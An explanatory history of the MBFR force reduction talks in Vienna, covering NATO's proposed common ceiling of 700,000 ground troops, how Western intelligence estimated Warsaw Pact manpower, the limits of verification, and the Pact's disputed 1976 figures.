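# Troop ceilings and the data dispute in the Vienna force reduction talks (MBFR), 1973–1989

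## The Vienna talks and why NATO proposed a ceiling on soldiers

In the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two military alliances of the Cold War, negotiated over cutting their armies in Central Europe. The talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973 and closed in 1989 without a treaty. NATO's central proposal was a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. By 1978 both sides had accepted that number in principle, but they never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact already had in the region, and so on how many it would have to remove.

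Twelve NATO states and seven Warsaw Pact states took part in the talks, and their delegates met every week in the Redoutensaal, a hall in the old imperial palace (Brady, *Negotiating European Security*, 1981). Only eleven of the nineteen would have had to cut troops under an agreement. Seven of these made up the reduction area, the territory where the cuts would apply, which NATO documents call the NATO Guidelines Area: West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in NATO, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the Warsaw Pact. The other four, the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, kept forces there. The Soviet Union had proposed this list of eleven in January 1973, according to a White House memorandum in *Opening Negotiations, December 1972–July 1973*, a chapter of the US State Department's documentary history.

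The list left out Hungary, where the Soviet Union also had troops. NATO worried that Soviet units might move there from the reduction area. NATO's *Alliance Approach to Negotiations on MBFR* (1973), the negotiating paper the allies adopted two weeks before the talks began, left the question of Hungary open. France did not take part in the talks. The allies ruled out any cut to the French troops in West Germany, though they included those troops in their internal totals.

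NATO governments had offered force reduction talks at Reykjavik in 1968 and in Rome in 1970. The Soviet Union wanted a Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe instead, which it meant to limit to the non-military side of détente, the easing of tension between the blocs. Each side agreed to attend the other's conference in exchange for its own. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on European security, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled on both after their Moscow summit of May 1972. The troop talks were to begin a month after the security conference ended, which both governments expected in September 1973. The security conference lasted until August 1975, but the Vienna talks started without waiting for it to end.

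The East therefore came to Vienna mainly because it had promised to. In Brady's account, it merely agreed to "go along". It also did not accept the name of the talks. In November 1972 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the US Secretary of State that Moscow had never agreed to the word "balanced", whose meaning he found unclear. He preferred "reciprocal". The exchange appears in NATO's *Compendium of MBFR Material*, a running digest of the alliance's papers.

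The Nixon administration had its own reason to negotiate: pressure in the US Senate, led by Senator Mike Mansfield, to bring more American troops home. In May 1967 NATO had announced the withdrawal of 35,000 American troops and a British brigade from Central Europe, and West Germany had then announced plans to cut its defence budget. As Brady explains, the talks gave the administration an argument for delay, because it could trade American withdrawals for Soviet ones instead of making them for nothing. The administration used this argument mostly at home, but also with allies whose voters wanted smaller armies.

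### Why soldiers

The unit of account in a limit on armed forces is what the limit counts, such as soldiers, tanks or divisions. A limit on computing power might count chips. The ceiling is the largest number of units that a party may keep. The baseline is the starting figure that the parties use to calculate cuts and, later, to judge compliance. In Vienna, NATO's unit was manpower, meaning active-duty military personnel, and at first only those in the ground forces.

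NATO's planners first considered cutting units rather than limiting soldiers. The political guidelines for their first study, which went to ministers in May 1970, required both alliances to give up identical units. The working group soon found that units with the same name differed from one NATO army to the next, and that Warsaw Pact formations differed from all of them. NATO's *First Draft of the Working Group Report* (1970) concluded that no valid direct comparison of divisions was possible. It suggested limits of 20 divisions for NATO and 60 for the Pact, on the basis that a Pact division normally had two-thirds the strength of a NATO one. A treaty that limited divisions would have required both alliances to agree on that ratio, and to keep agreeing as they reorganised their armies.

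The same draft ranked what to limit differently, with tanks first, aircraft second and personnel last. The group thought NATO could accept a Pact advantage of two to one in each, which meant 10,000 tanks against 5,000 and a million men against half a million, over an area that included the three westernmost military districts of the Soviet Union. The ranking followed the threat, since the Pact's lead was larger in tanks and aircraft than in troops. In NATO's *Report on the Study of Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1970), the version the group agreed at the end of that October, the Pact had 1.4 million ground troops in this larger area against NATO's 730,000, a ratio of 1.9 to one. It had 22,000 tanks against 6,000, or 3.7 to one, and the ratio in aircraft was about the same as in tanks.

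In its October 1973 paper, NATO proposed approximate parity in ground forces through a common manpower ceiling. It explicitly said it would not seek parity in heavy weapons, although a ceiling on tanks would seem the obvious remedy if tanks were the danger. No single argument seems to have decided the matter. Several considerations favored a manpower ceiling, and some of them have to be inferred from what officials said about other things.

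One reason NATO proposed a ceiling on soldiers was that equality in soldiers looked attainable and equality in tanks did not. In 1970 the working group had called parity an ideal and "certainly unattainable" goal even for manpower. But within the smaller reduction area of 1973, Western intelligence put the Pact's ground troops at 925,000, against 777,000 for NATO, a ratio of about 1.2 to one. Diplomats could therefore credibly propose that the process end in equal numbers, a goal that newspapers could report.

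NATO also preferred a ceiling on soldiers because a ceiling on tanks would have limited its own tanks. The allies wanted the largest possible reduction in the Pact's combat capability and the smallest possible reduction in their own, and NATO's paper stated this almost as bluntly. They also wanted the United States to keep its heavy equipment stored in Western Europe after its soldiers had left, because Soviet units could return overland from the western Soviet Union much faster than American units could cross the Atlantic. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and from September 1973 also Secretary of State, doubted that equipment ceilings would help. "You don't really know whom they work for," he told the Secretary of Defense in March 1974, in a telephone call recorded in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, the chapter of the State Department's documents that covers the talks.

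The alternative to a manpower ceiling with the strongest case in principle was a combined measure of fighting power, because a manpower ceiling counts a soldier in a tank division the same as a clerk in a depot, despite their different military value. Lord Carrington, the British defence minister, told Kissinger on 2 August 1973 that Britain would rather judge by combat effectiveness than by numbers. "We need a formula," Kissinger replied. In his experience, haggling with the Russians from an arbitrary position became an endurance test, and the best hope was a theory they could be brought to accept before the fight over details began. When Carrington raised combat effectiveness again, Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff said that the British wanted a common ceiling defined as combat capacity, while the Americans wanted numbers, "which we consider the same".

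Equal troop numbers did not mean equal combat capability, but the Americans had a practical argument for counting only soldiers. NATO's staff had spent much of 1972 trying to show that the Pact's forces were offensive in nature and NATO's defensive, and the exercise had gone badly. The British member of the working group thought that sorting weapons into "offensive" and "defensive" would only make the negotiations longer and more complicated. The American member objected, according to the summary in NATO's compendium, that answering Eastern counter-arguments about quality would require the alliance to publish details of its own forces that it wanted to keep secret. A combined index would have run into both objections at every session. The allies compromised on the wording. The October paper defined the common ceiling as approximate parity "taking into account" combat capability in manpower,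 heavy weapons and deployment, but it set a numerical limit only on manpower.

Domestic politics was probably another reason to propose a ceiling on soldiers. Mansfield was asking for soldiers to come home, and a treaty that limited their number would directly address that demand. Kissinger told Carrington that too small a cut "won't do for us domestically".

NATO's verification studies, however, had concluded that inspectors could check a cut in whole units or major equipment more easily than one that thinned out personnel. Withdrawing a regiment leaves empty barracks and tank sheds, while a regiment that has lost a tenth of its men looks much as it did before. For the first reductions, NATO therefore wanted the Pact to withdraw complete units with their equipment, but the ceiling that was supposed to follow limited only the number of soldiers.

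### Where 700,000 came from

The idea of setting a ceiling, rather than a cut of a certain size, goes back to an Italian note and a British contribution that the working group took up in 1970. Until then, the group had built models that cut each side's forces by a fixed percentage to see what was left. Under its criteria, it could hardly find a solution that the Soviet Union might accept and that would not disadvantage NATO. So in the 1970 report, NATO's planners proposed reversing the procedure. They would first establish the minimum force NATO required, then work out what balancing force the Pact could safely have, and derive the size of the cuts from that.

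Other schemes remained under consideration. NATO's *Draft Compendium of MBFR Material* (1972), an earlier part of the same digest, has separate chapters on a balanced ceiling (with the common ceiling as one variant), on cuts confined to stationed forces, meaning troops on foreign soil, and on a phased approach. The stationed-forces version appealed to Washington for a while because it would not have cut the West European armies. It was dropped in July 1973, after the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had some 460,000 ground troops in the reduction area rather than 390,000. Two of Kissinger's staff calculated that, under a common ceiling for stationed troops with a 10 per cent Western cut, the United States would withdraw 34,000 men, while the Soviet withdrawal would rise from 83,000 to 153,000. They called the result "ridiculous" as a proposal.

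Both estimates of Soviet troop strength imply the same ceiling of 307,000 men, because the ceiling depended only on Western strength. When the estimate rose by 70,000, the Soviet cut needed to reach the ceiling rose by the same amount.

NATO adopted a ceiling on each alliance as a whole, which made the imbalance look smaller and let the Pact spread its reductions over Polish, Czechoslovak, East German and Soviet units. The October paper limited the allies' cut in ground manpower to 10 per cent and called for the Pact to come down to the resulting level. Ten per cent off 777,000 leaves 699,300, which the allies rounded to "approximately 700,000" for the ceiling.

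In 1970 the planners had objected to models that deduced the remaining forces from "arbitrarily imposed percentage reductions", and had promised to start from what defence required. In 1973 the remaining force was again a percentage of the existing one. If NATO had had 860,000 soldiers in the area, the same two rules would have given a ceiling of about 775,000. The calculation therefore did not show that Central Europe could be defended with 700,000 men but not with 650,000.

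The 10 per cent cut reflected a rough judgement about how much the allies could bear to lose. The British thought even that was too much for the alliance as a whole. Dobrynin had suggested to Kissinger a simple cut of 5 per cent. Kissinger thought it too small to satisfy opinion at home, and Sonnenfeldt objected that the margin of error in inspection might be larger than 5 per cent, which would make it impossible to tell whether the cut had happened. NATO's negotiators were to mention a total of about 700,000 "at a suitable moment" and test the reaction, but not to make Soviet agreement to the figure a condition of a first agreement.

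### The opening proposals of November 1973

The Soviet Union made the first proposal, a draft agreement, on 8 November. It called for equal percentage reductions, which Brady puts at about 17 per cent of each side's forces in three annual stages. The reductions would cover both weapons and men in ground, air and nuclear forces.

The West replied on 22 November with a two-phase plan. In the first phase, only the two superpowers would withdraw troops, each removing about 15 per cent of its ground forces in the area. The United States would withdraw 29,000 of its 193,000 soldiers, who could leave their equipment behind. The Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of five divisions, with 68,000 of its 460,000 soldiers and 1,700 main battle tanks. In the second phase, both alliances would go down to the common ceiling, and the European allies and Canada would make most of the further Western cuts.

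The two plans lead to different places, as the West's own figures for ground troops make plain. (The Soviet draft also covered air forces, so this is only the part of it that can be compared.)

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pact soldiers per NATO soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western figures, November 1973 | 777,000 | 925,000 | 1.19 |
| After equal cuts of 17 per cent | 645,000 | 768,000 | 1.19 |
| After the West's first phase | 748,000 | 857,000 | 1.15 |
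| After the common ceiling | 700,000 | 700,000 | 1.00 |

Cutting both forces by 17 percent would leave the ratio between them unchanged. The Pact would give up 157,000 men and NATO 132,000, leaving the Pact with 123,000 more than NATO, down from 148,000. The common ceiling would eliminate the Pact's lead by cutting NATO by 77,000 men and the Pact by 225,000, almost a quarter of its force.

Moscow defended its formula as a way to keep the peace. In September 1973 the Soviet government wrote to Kissinger that reductions must not upset the existing balance of forces in Central Europe, and that cuts of equal percentage were "a just and realistic approach". James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, saw this as an old manoeuvre. In 1974 he said that the Soviet Union first builds up a preponderance and then offers to scale down one for one, which leaves the preponderance in place.

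Which side had the better argument depended on whether the Pact had more soldiers. If both alliances had started with 777,000, equal cuts of 17 per cent would have left each with 645,000, which is itself a common ceiling, though a lower one. Unequal cuts would have given NATO superiority. The East maintained that rough parity already existed and that the demand for unequal cuts was an attempt to win a military advantage. If the Western estimate was right, however, the equal cuts the East proposed would have preserved the Pact's superiority.

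The Western formula also depends more on the count than the Eastern one. An error of 100,000 in the Pact's baseline changes its cut by 17,000 under the Eastern plan, which removes 17 per cent of the baseline, but by the full 100,000 under the Western plan, which reduces the baseline to 700,000. The West insisted that no treaty was possible without agreed figures for both sides, and the East dismissed this as a delaying tactic. Whatever the tactical motives, each side's position suited its own formula.

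Hardly anyone in Washington expected the Soviet Union to accept the first Western offer. Kissinger told Carrington that Soviet negotiators would face "tanks against nothing" and could not sell that to the Politburo. In an estimate of 4 October 1973, the US intelligence agencies also predicted that Moscow would react very negatively to the demand that it withdraw a tank army, and would refuse to accept a common ceiling as the goal of later talks. They thought it might eventually settle for a smaller cut of 10 to 15 per cent, limited to American and Soviet ground troops. Somewhat more Soviet than American soldiers would leave, and the cut would include some American nuclear weapons to make up the difference.

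### One ceiling for each alliance, or a limit for each country

The proposals also differed on whom the limits would apply to. NATO wanted a collective ceiling for each alliance, which could divide its total among its members as it liked. Only the American and Soviet contingents would have their own ceilings within the total. The East wanted what amounted to a national ceiling for each of the eleven states whose forces were up for reduction.

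It had in mind West Germany, whose armed forces, the Bundeswehr, supplied nearly half of NATO's manpower and tanks in the reduction area. Under a collective ceiling, NATO could use West German troops to replace any that Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands cut, and all three were under pressure to make cuts. Brady thinks this prospect must have worried Eastern governments, since only West Germany looked able to make up the numbers.

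A CIA memorandum of December 1973, cited in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, calculated that under the Soviet draft West German forces would take about 47 per cent of all NATO's reductions. The West German army would lose more than 50,000 men and might end up under a permanent ceiling of about 270,000. A Pentagon analysis added that Soviet soldiers who left East Germany would go home and remain soldiers, whereas West German soldiers were already at home, so reducing their numbers meant disbanding units and destroying their equipment.

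NATO objected partly on military grounds and partly on principle. The allies wanted to decide among themselves how to distribute the second-phase cuts. They were also determined that no agreement should give Moscow a say in how Western Europe organised its defence or hinder the growth of a European union, and NATO's paper listed both conditions among its guidelines. In January 1974 the White House instructed its delegation to tell the allies and the Soviets that only American and Soviet forces would have sub-ceilings.

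The West Germans were less hostile to a limit than one might expect. Georg Leber, their defence minister, wanted the second phase spelled out so that German troops clearly fell under it. Kissinger understood this as a way to hold off unilateral cuts in the Bundeswehr rather than hasten them, since Leber could then tell politicians in Bonn that reductions required international consent and that cutting the army unilaterally would break an agreement. Nixon had answered Mansfield's pressure for unilateral American cuts in much the same way.

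A collective ceiling also required just one total for each alliance and separate figures for American and Soviet forces, whereas national ceilings would have required a believable total for each of the eleven states.

### The nuclear offer of 1975

From the beginning, American officials held back an additional offer, which they called the "sweetener", to make it easier for the Soviet Union to give up the tank army. In its final form, the offer was that the 29,000 soldiers would leave Central Europe together with 36 launchers for Pershing ballistic missiles, 54 F-4 aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons, and 1,000 nuclear warheads.

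Kissinger told colleagues in January 1974 that without the nuclear offer there was not "a snowball's chance in hell" of an agreement. Yet NATO took almost two more years to make it. Some in the State Department thought that an early offer would waste leverage. The British wanted to know whether it would put a lasting ceiling on NATO's nuclear arms and how it would affect the parallel talks on strategic weapons, where Moscow was already demanding limits on American aircraft based in Europe.

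This was a small concession. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, and Schlesinger told Kissinger that the Pentagon had no idea what it would do with some of them. In July 1974 Schlesinger said that the package would remove "an albatross from our necks" and get the tank army out as well. At the same meeting he agreed to include air force personnel in the count. This led the West to add a second number to the common ceiling, about 900,000 ground and air personnel combined, which included the 700,000 limit on ground troops.

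The West presented the nuclear offer in December 1975. Brady notes that this was the first time its position held out the prospect of limits on Western weapons as well as Eastern ones. Withdrawing a thousand warheads might compensate Moscow for the loss of 1,700 tanks, but the offer left the proposed manpower ceilings unchanged. It also did not settle the dispute over how many soldiers the East had, so it gave Moscow no reason to remove soldiers it denied having.

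The Eastern governments later made concessions on principle. In June 1978 they accepted parity and a collective ceiling of 700,000 ground troops as the goal of the talks, and in November 1980 they apparently gave up national ceilings by proposing a three-year collective freeze. Both times they expected the West to use the Pact's own figures for its forces, first presented in June 1976, which put its ground troops at 805,000.

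## How Western intelligence estimated Warsaw Pact troop numbers

When the talks opened, the West estimated the Pact's ground troops at 925,000. American satellites and aircraft could photograph tanks, barracks and firing ranges, but the photographs did not show how many men lived in a barracks. The CIA acknowledged in *Peacetime Posture of Warsaw Pact Ground Force Divisions* (1972) that no intelligence source directly measured the strength of Soviet divisions. Analysts had to infer the number of soldiers from photographs, classified Pact documents, and reports from agents and former soldiers.

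### From a list of units to a number of men

Western analysts began by listing units. This was the most reliable part of the work, because a division has garrisons, vehicle parks and training grounds that can be seen from the air. By May 1972 the CIA was confident that the Soviet Union had 27 divisions in the reduction area: 20 in East Germany, five in Czechoslovakia and two in Poland. The East Germans, Poles and Czechoslovaks had another 33.

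The analysts then estimated how many posts each kind of division would have in wartime. They had no official Soviet table of organisation, which lists a unit's posts and equipment, so they relied on other military papers. They estimated about 10,500 men for a motorised rifle division (infantry carried in armoured vehicles) and about 8,500 for a tank division. Vehicle counts gave them some assurance that divisions of the same kind were alike. In low-level photographs of two Soviet divisions in East Germany, they counted about 2,450 major items of equipment in the motorised rifle division and 2,300 in the tank division. The other 25 Soviet divisions in the area looked much the same.

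Analysts then applied a manning level, the share of those wartime posts that a unit fills in peacetime. The evidence for the Soviet divisions was thin and included only a few human sources. The CIA reasoned that these divisions must be at or near full strength because they would meet any NATO attack first and had no Soviet reservists nearby to fill gaps. Two men who had served in East Germany said that their regiment was at full strength as of 1964. A third said that in 1969 the maintenance battalion of his tank division lacked two of its nine platoons because of a shortage of men. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Buildup Capabilities* (October 1972) gave a likely level of 90 to 95 per cent. It attributed the shortfall to men on leave, in hospital or at military schools, and to gaps between one intake of conscripts and the next.

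Western analysts knew more about the Polish and Czechoslovak armies. Bird and Bird explain in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, a history the agency published, that good military sources "virtually flooded out" of the Pact countries after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The most important was Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski of the Polish General Staff, who made contact in 1972. According to official Polish documents, the best divisions had 80 to 100 per cent of their men, the weakest had about 20 per cent, and those in the middle category fell anywhere in between. But soldiers who had served in the best divisions remembered larger shortages, and one put his own division at 75 per cent. Eight Czechoslovak divisions had about 70 per cent of their men, two had about 30 per cent, and two more had none until mobilisation. The CIA thought that only the six East German divisions were at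 full strength.

The CIA had fewer informants for divisions inside the Soviet Union, so it estimated their manning from their equipment and tactical firing ranges. It grouped 53 divisions by these two measures, then matched the groups to the few units that former soldiers had described. A division with no more than half the usual number of ranges probably had 10 to 30 per cent of its men. One with most of its ranges but only 40 to 75 per cent of its equipment probably had between half and three-quarters of its men. The method could distinguish a skeleton division from a nearly complete one, but it was too imprecise to supply a baseline for a treaty, since a division in the second group with 10,000 posts might have had anywhere from 5,000 to 7,500 men.

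The last category was everyone outside the divisions: headquarters staffs, artillery and missile brigades, signallers, instructors and students at military schools, depot workers, and the rear services that supply and repair an army. Analysts knew least about this group. In 1969 the CIA called support units above division level the most significant gap in its knowledge, and in October 1972 it still did not know how many such units existed in peacetime or how strong they were. It therefore estimated Soviet ground forces in Eastern Europe at between 365,000 and 495,000 men and the East European armies at between 310,000 and 435,000, with Hungary included in both ranges.

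The manning level alone could change the estimate substantially. Of the 27 Soviet divisions in the reduction area, 13 were motorised rifle divisions and 14 were tank divisions. With 10,500 wartime posts in each motorised rifle division and 8,500 in each tank division, they had 255,500 wartime posts in total.

| Assumed manning level | Men in the 27 Soviet divisions |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 255,500 |
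| 95 per cent | 242,700 |
| 90 per cent | 230,000 |
| 85 per cent | 217,200 |

Lowering the manning level from 100 to 90 per cent removes about 25,500 men without changing the number of divisions, tanks or barracks. Even the CIA's range of 90 to 95 per cent leaves almost 13,000 men in doubt in this example, which covers only Soviet divisions. If analysts had assumed 95 per cent manning in estimating the Pact's ground troops at 925,000, and the true level was 90, their estimate would have been nearly 49,000 too high. That error would have been larger than the entire American withdrawal of 29,000 men that NATO offered in November 1973.

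Using a single manning level for a whole division could also mislead analysts. The CIA (1983) found that Soviet commanders in understrength units concentrated their men in a few subunits and in critical posts such as tank driver, partly by personal preference. A division that was not ready for war could therefore include a well-manned regiment, and a regiment that was ready could include an almost empty battalion. Even if a defector accurately reported that his own regiment was full, analysts could infer little about neighboring regiments.

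### The revision of December 1973

Two months into the talks, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a joint recount, *Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973). It raised the estimate of total Pact manpower from 1,040,000 to about 1,130,000. Almost all of the increase was in air personnel, which rose from an estimated 112,000 to 202,000, while the estimate for ground forces rose only from 925,000 to 927,000.

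Nearly all of the increase came from the East European air forces, whose estimated strength rose from 55,000 men to 142,000, while the Soviet figure rose by fewer than 4,000. The agencies raised their estimates because they had new information and had dropped what they called the conventional belief that the Pact could run large air forces with very few support staff. Their new method included the rear services that the old one had missed. They had no evidence that the Pact had recruited more men.

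The memorandum also gave margins of error of 10 per cent for men in operational and direct support units, 15 to 25 per cent for headquarters, rear services and support at army level and above, and 25 per cent for defence ministries, academies, schools and hospitals. Because the Soviet forces in the area had little of this overhead, the agencies judged the Soviet total accurate within 10 per cent and the East European totals within 15 per cent.

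For ground troops alone, those margins amount to 46,000 of the 460,000 Soviet soldiers (10 per cent) and 70,000 of the 467,000 East Europeans (15 per cent). If both errors ran in the same direction, the true total could have been anywhere from 811,000 to 1,043,000, and reaching 700,000 would have required a cut of between 111,000 and 343,000. If the errors were independent, the likely range would be narrower, about 84,000 either way. The Pact declared 805,000 in 1976, which is just below even the wider range.

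The margins may also have been too narrow. The new East European air figure was more than two and a half times the old one, an error far beyond 25 per cent. A margin of error reflects analysts' known doubts about their method, and they had not suspected the fault in the old one. The estimate of Soviet ground troops had also risen earlier in 1973, from 390,000 to 460,000. The agencies said they trusted the new figures more than the old, which was reasonable, but a negotiator who had seen both revisions might still have expected another.

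### Who was a ground soldier

Some of the uncertainty came from how troops were classified rather than from the evidence. NATO wanted a ceiling on ground troops, but the Pact's armies did not divide neatly into ground and air forces. Poland and Czechoslovakia had separate commands for national air defence, with anti-aircraft missiles, guns and radar. The American analysts had to count these men as either ground or air forces.

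| National air-defence troops, December 1973 | Total | Entered as air | Entered as ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 45,200 | 18,500 | 26,700 |
| Czechoslovakia | 25,700 | 10,800 | 14,900 |
| East Germany | 22,100 | 22,100 | 0 |
| All three | 93,000 | 51,400 | 41,600 |

The CIA and DIA called this division arbitrary and conceded that they mostly lacked good intelligence to support it. They offered an alternative that counted air defence separately, which lowered the ground force total from 927,000 to 886,000. Under a ceiling of 700,000, this would have reduced the Pact's cut from 227,000 men to 186,000. The agencies noted that the Pact's negotiators had not raised the matter, "perhaps because they realize" that the existing categories tended to undercount their forces.

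Another rule excluded border guards and internal security troops, of whom the three East European countries had between 120,000 and 175,000. Even the lower figure exceeded the size of the East German army. Some of the excluded units had tanks and armoured personnel carriers, and the agencies thought their combat capability approached that of regular ground forces. NATO (1975) left such forces out of the totals for both alliances that it gave its negotiators, although it described them as trained and equipped for war and said they would come under military authority if one began.

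### The assessment for January 1983

Ten years later the method had become far more detailed. The CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984), which it drafted with the DIA, gives the American position on Pact strength as of 1 January 1983. It covers all uniformed servicemen on active duty except naval personnel and counts the men on each unit's roster, whether or not they were present on a given day.

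| 1 January 1983 | Ground, in divisions | Ground, outside divisions | All ground | Air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces | 280,500 | 207,000 | 487,500 | 58,500 | 545,000 |
| East Germany | 61,500 | 62,000 | 123,500 | 38,500 | 162,000 |
| Poland | 99,000 | 135,000 | 234,000 | 92,500 | 326,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 66,000 | 81,000 | 147,000 | 57,000 | 204,500 |
| Warsaw Pact | 506,500 | 485,500 | 992,000 | 246,000 | 1,238,500 |

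(The figures for troops outside divisions come from subtraction. The analysts rounded each of the others separately, so the totals do not add exactly.)

Almost half of the ground troops, 485,500 men, served outside the divisions, where the evidence was poorest. In the Polish army the share was 58 per cent.

A reader who set these totals beside those of 1973 would conclude that ground forces had grown by 65,000 men and air forces by 44,000. But by 1983 the United States was counting all East European air-defence troops as air personnel. The same rule applied to the 1973 estimate gives about 885,000 ground and 244,000 air personnel, so the estimated growth was almost entirely in ground forces and came to more than 100,000. (The comparison is rough, because the rule for 1983 also counted helicopter personnel who supported ground forces as ground troops.)

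The most instructive change from the previous year's estimate concerned the Soviet divisions. They had been reorganising and adding subunits for some time, and analysts had assumed, while acknowledging the uncertainty, that the number of men was growing in proportion. Evidence that arrived after January 1982 contradicted this for at least part of the expansion. Some units had gained new elements without gaining men, and the motorised rifle regiments of reorganised tank divisions had two motorised rifle battalions instead of three. The analysts lowered their figure by between 100 and 700 men per division, or 11,800 in all. They now estimated that motorised rifle divisions had filled 85 per cent of their wartime posts and tank divisions 90 per cent, slightly below the levels the CIA had thought likely in 1972.

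Direct evidence about manning had lowered the count, but additions, largely in the least visible categories, outweighed this and raised the estimate of all Soviet ground troops by 3,000. Analysts added about 9,100 men by reassessing the rear services and the *komendatury*, or military commandants' offices, and by including troops who worked in shops, officers' clubs, sports organisations and bands. Newly identified depots and training-area units, together with new air assault battalions, added several thousand more.

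The analysts would continue to use changes in a unit's structure as the first sign of a change in its manpower, but the direct evidence suggested "caution in assuming too rigid a link between the two". They also warned that they risked counting the same men twice, or counting civilians as soldiers, when they assessed training units and rear services. Although the memorandum's rounding rules allowed for entries as small as five men, the analysts were less certain about Soviet forces than they had been the year before.

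### What outsiders could monitor

An estimate accurate enough to show a large imbalance may still be too coarse to verify compliance with a limit. An interagency group in Washington examined this problem in a verification annex to *MBFR Options*, a paper that Charles Hill, a senior State Department official, sent to the White House in August 1983. According to Hill (1983), a limit on manpower was much harder to verify than any limit on strategic weapons because intelligence analysts had to infer the number of men from the structure of forces.

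According to the annex, American intelligence could monitor the withdrawal of large Soviet combat units promptly and with high confidence, given the inspections and other associated measures that the West was proposing. Some doubt might remain about whether every man and weapon had gone. It could have only moderate confidence that an East European unit had disbanded, and then only if the unit's equipment was removed, mothballed or scrapped, since the men would simply go home. It would have low confidence in monitoring cuts in East European manpower outside units.

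American analysts expected to notice quickly if the Soviet Union formed a large new combat unit in the area after the reductions, but they did not expect to notice if it sent extra men in small groups to units already there. Only a very large increase of this kind was likely to show in the short term, and even then proof might take months. Additions to the East European armies could be harder still to detect. The options paper expressed low confidence in promptly detecting violations of "up to several tens of thousands" of men. Confidence would also remain low for non-combat elements, which made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces, or roughly 250,000 men on the American figures. Inspections would help to clarify how units were organised, but the group did not think they could replace estimates with a headcount.

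These gaps created a legal and political problem because the West would often have been unable to say whether the Pact was above or below a precise ceiling of 700,000. The group did not regard them as a danger to NATO's defence. A few thousand extra clerks and drivers would not let the Pact overrun West Germany, and any build-up large enough to do so would involve units and weapons that intelligence could see.

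Tanks would have been easier to count than troops. In May 1974 the CIA and DIA (1974) raised their estimate of Pact tanks in the reduction area from 15,500 to 16,000, an increase of about 3 per cent, and could list the tanks by type and location. In "Beans and Bean Counters", a November 1974 essay that circulated with the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Theater Forces* (1974), an intelligence officer recalled that analysts had repeatedly warned officials in 1970 and 1971 against proposals to cut manpower without tying the men to units. He still thought the choice of manpower inevitable, because men were "the one common denominator all can agree upon". He added that few of the manning levels then in use had any decent evidence behind them.

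### Disagreements inside the West

According to the same essay, the evidence was so poor because military intelligence before the talks had cared mainly about the army the Pact could field in a war. Analysts counted weapons and units first, and when they estimated men, they estimated wartime strength. Few people outside the office that estimated Soviet military spending were interested in how many men were actually in barracks in peacetime. In 1970, NATO's working group admitted that it had been unable to rely with confidence on its own figures for either alliance.

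Estimators also sometimes kept old figures long after the evidence contradicted them. Between 1954 and 1959 the Soviet Union announced cuts of more than two million men, and good evidence showed that it was making large ones. American military estimators kept their total at 4.2 million, the figure they had used since 1948. They had missed the Soviet build-up during the Korean War, so subtracting the announced cuts would have produced an obviously low figure. By the mid-1960s most of them were ready to accept the 3.6 million that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given for January 1960. Even then, according to the CIA essay, the American army, navy and air force each insisted that the Soviets had cut services other than its own counterpart.

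When the Vienna talks began, the CIA, the DIA and a Pentagon task force all sent figures to the American delegation, and many of the figures conflicted. The CIA and the DIA worked from the same raw material but defined categories differently. The DIA also tried to stay consistent with the listings it published for military planners, while the CIA recalculated for each request whenever it had new evidence or a better method. The confusion of the first session forced the two agencies to coordinate, though one essayist doubted that their cooperation would outlast the talks.

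The allies found it harder to agree among themselves. NATO's October 1975 paper on ground forces derived Pact strengths from tables of organisation that the allies had agreed, but notes to its Polish and Czechoslovak tables still record that "there are no agreed NATO figures". In 1973, West Germany disclosed an estimate of 180,000 Pact air personnel, when the American figure was still 112,000. The United States later revised its figure to 202,000, above the West German estimate.

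NATO's official description of the threat, a series of documents known as MC 161, was meant to guide military planning, but the CIA essayist considered it essentially political. European governments used it in their budget debates, and each wanted the threat to itself to appear as large as possible. Washington had long tolerated this and used its own estimates at home. When it tried to bring the alliance's figures closer to its own, Europeans accused it of manipulating them to make Europe spend more on conventional forces. The essayist hoped the talks were changing this, since the allies were now debating the data for Vienna on their merits and mostly reaching the results the United States wanted.

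On one occasion, the United States expected its allies to overstate the Warsaw Pact's strength. An undated instruction in CIA files told American delegates to a NATO data conference what to do if the majority voted for Pact totals materially higher than those agreed in June. They were to reserve their position, state that they did not consider the figures the most accurate available, and submit better ones. They could consult the British beforehand and welcome their support.

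The Americans found it hard to win such arguments because they would not show most of their evidence. They had begun to share some of it with West Germany, but the essayist thought this might make matters worse because the Germans would soon want more and the other allies would resent being left out. National estimates therefore continued alongside the alliance's agreed ones. In October 1988, the British defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the Pact troop figures in that year's defence white paper came from the ministry's internal estimates because the Pact had still not published proper data (Hansard, *Warsaw pact central front forces*).

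## The Warsaw Pact's 1976 figures and the failed attempts to reconcile them

Until June 1976, only the West had presented troop figures in Vienna. The East proposed equal percentage cuts without saying what they were percentages of. In January 1976 Brezhnev offered Kissinger a first cut of 2 or 3 per cent of each alliance's troops, to come only from American and Soviet forces. He added that the two sides would need "an understanding on the strength of forces in Central Europe". The next morning Kissinger told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that "we can't give a reply until we know what your number is". According to the American record in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, Gromyko answered that Moscow was considering it.

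On 10 June, the Soviet delegation put the Pact's forces in the reduction area as of 1 January 1976 at 805,000 ground and 182,300 air personnel, 987,300 in all. This was only a few thousand more than the total the West had declared for NATO.

| Warsaw Pact personnel, 1976 | Eastern figure | Western estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 805,000 | 962,000 | 157,000 |
| Air | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 |
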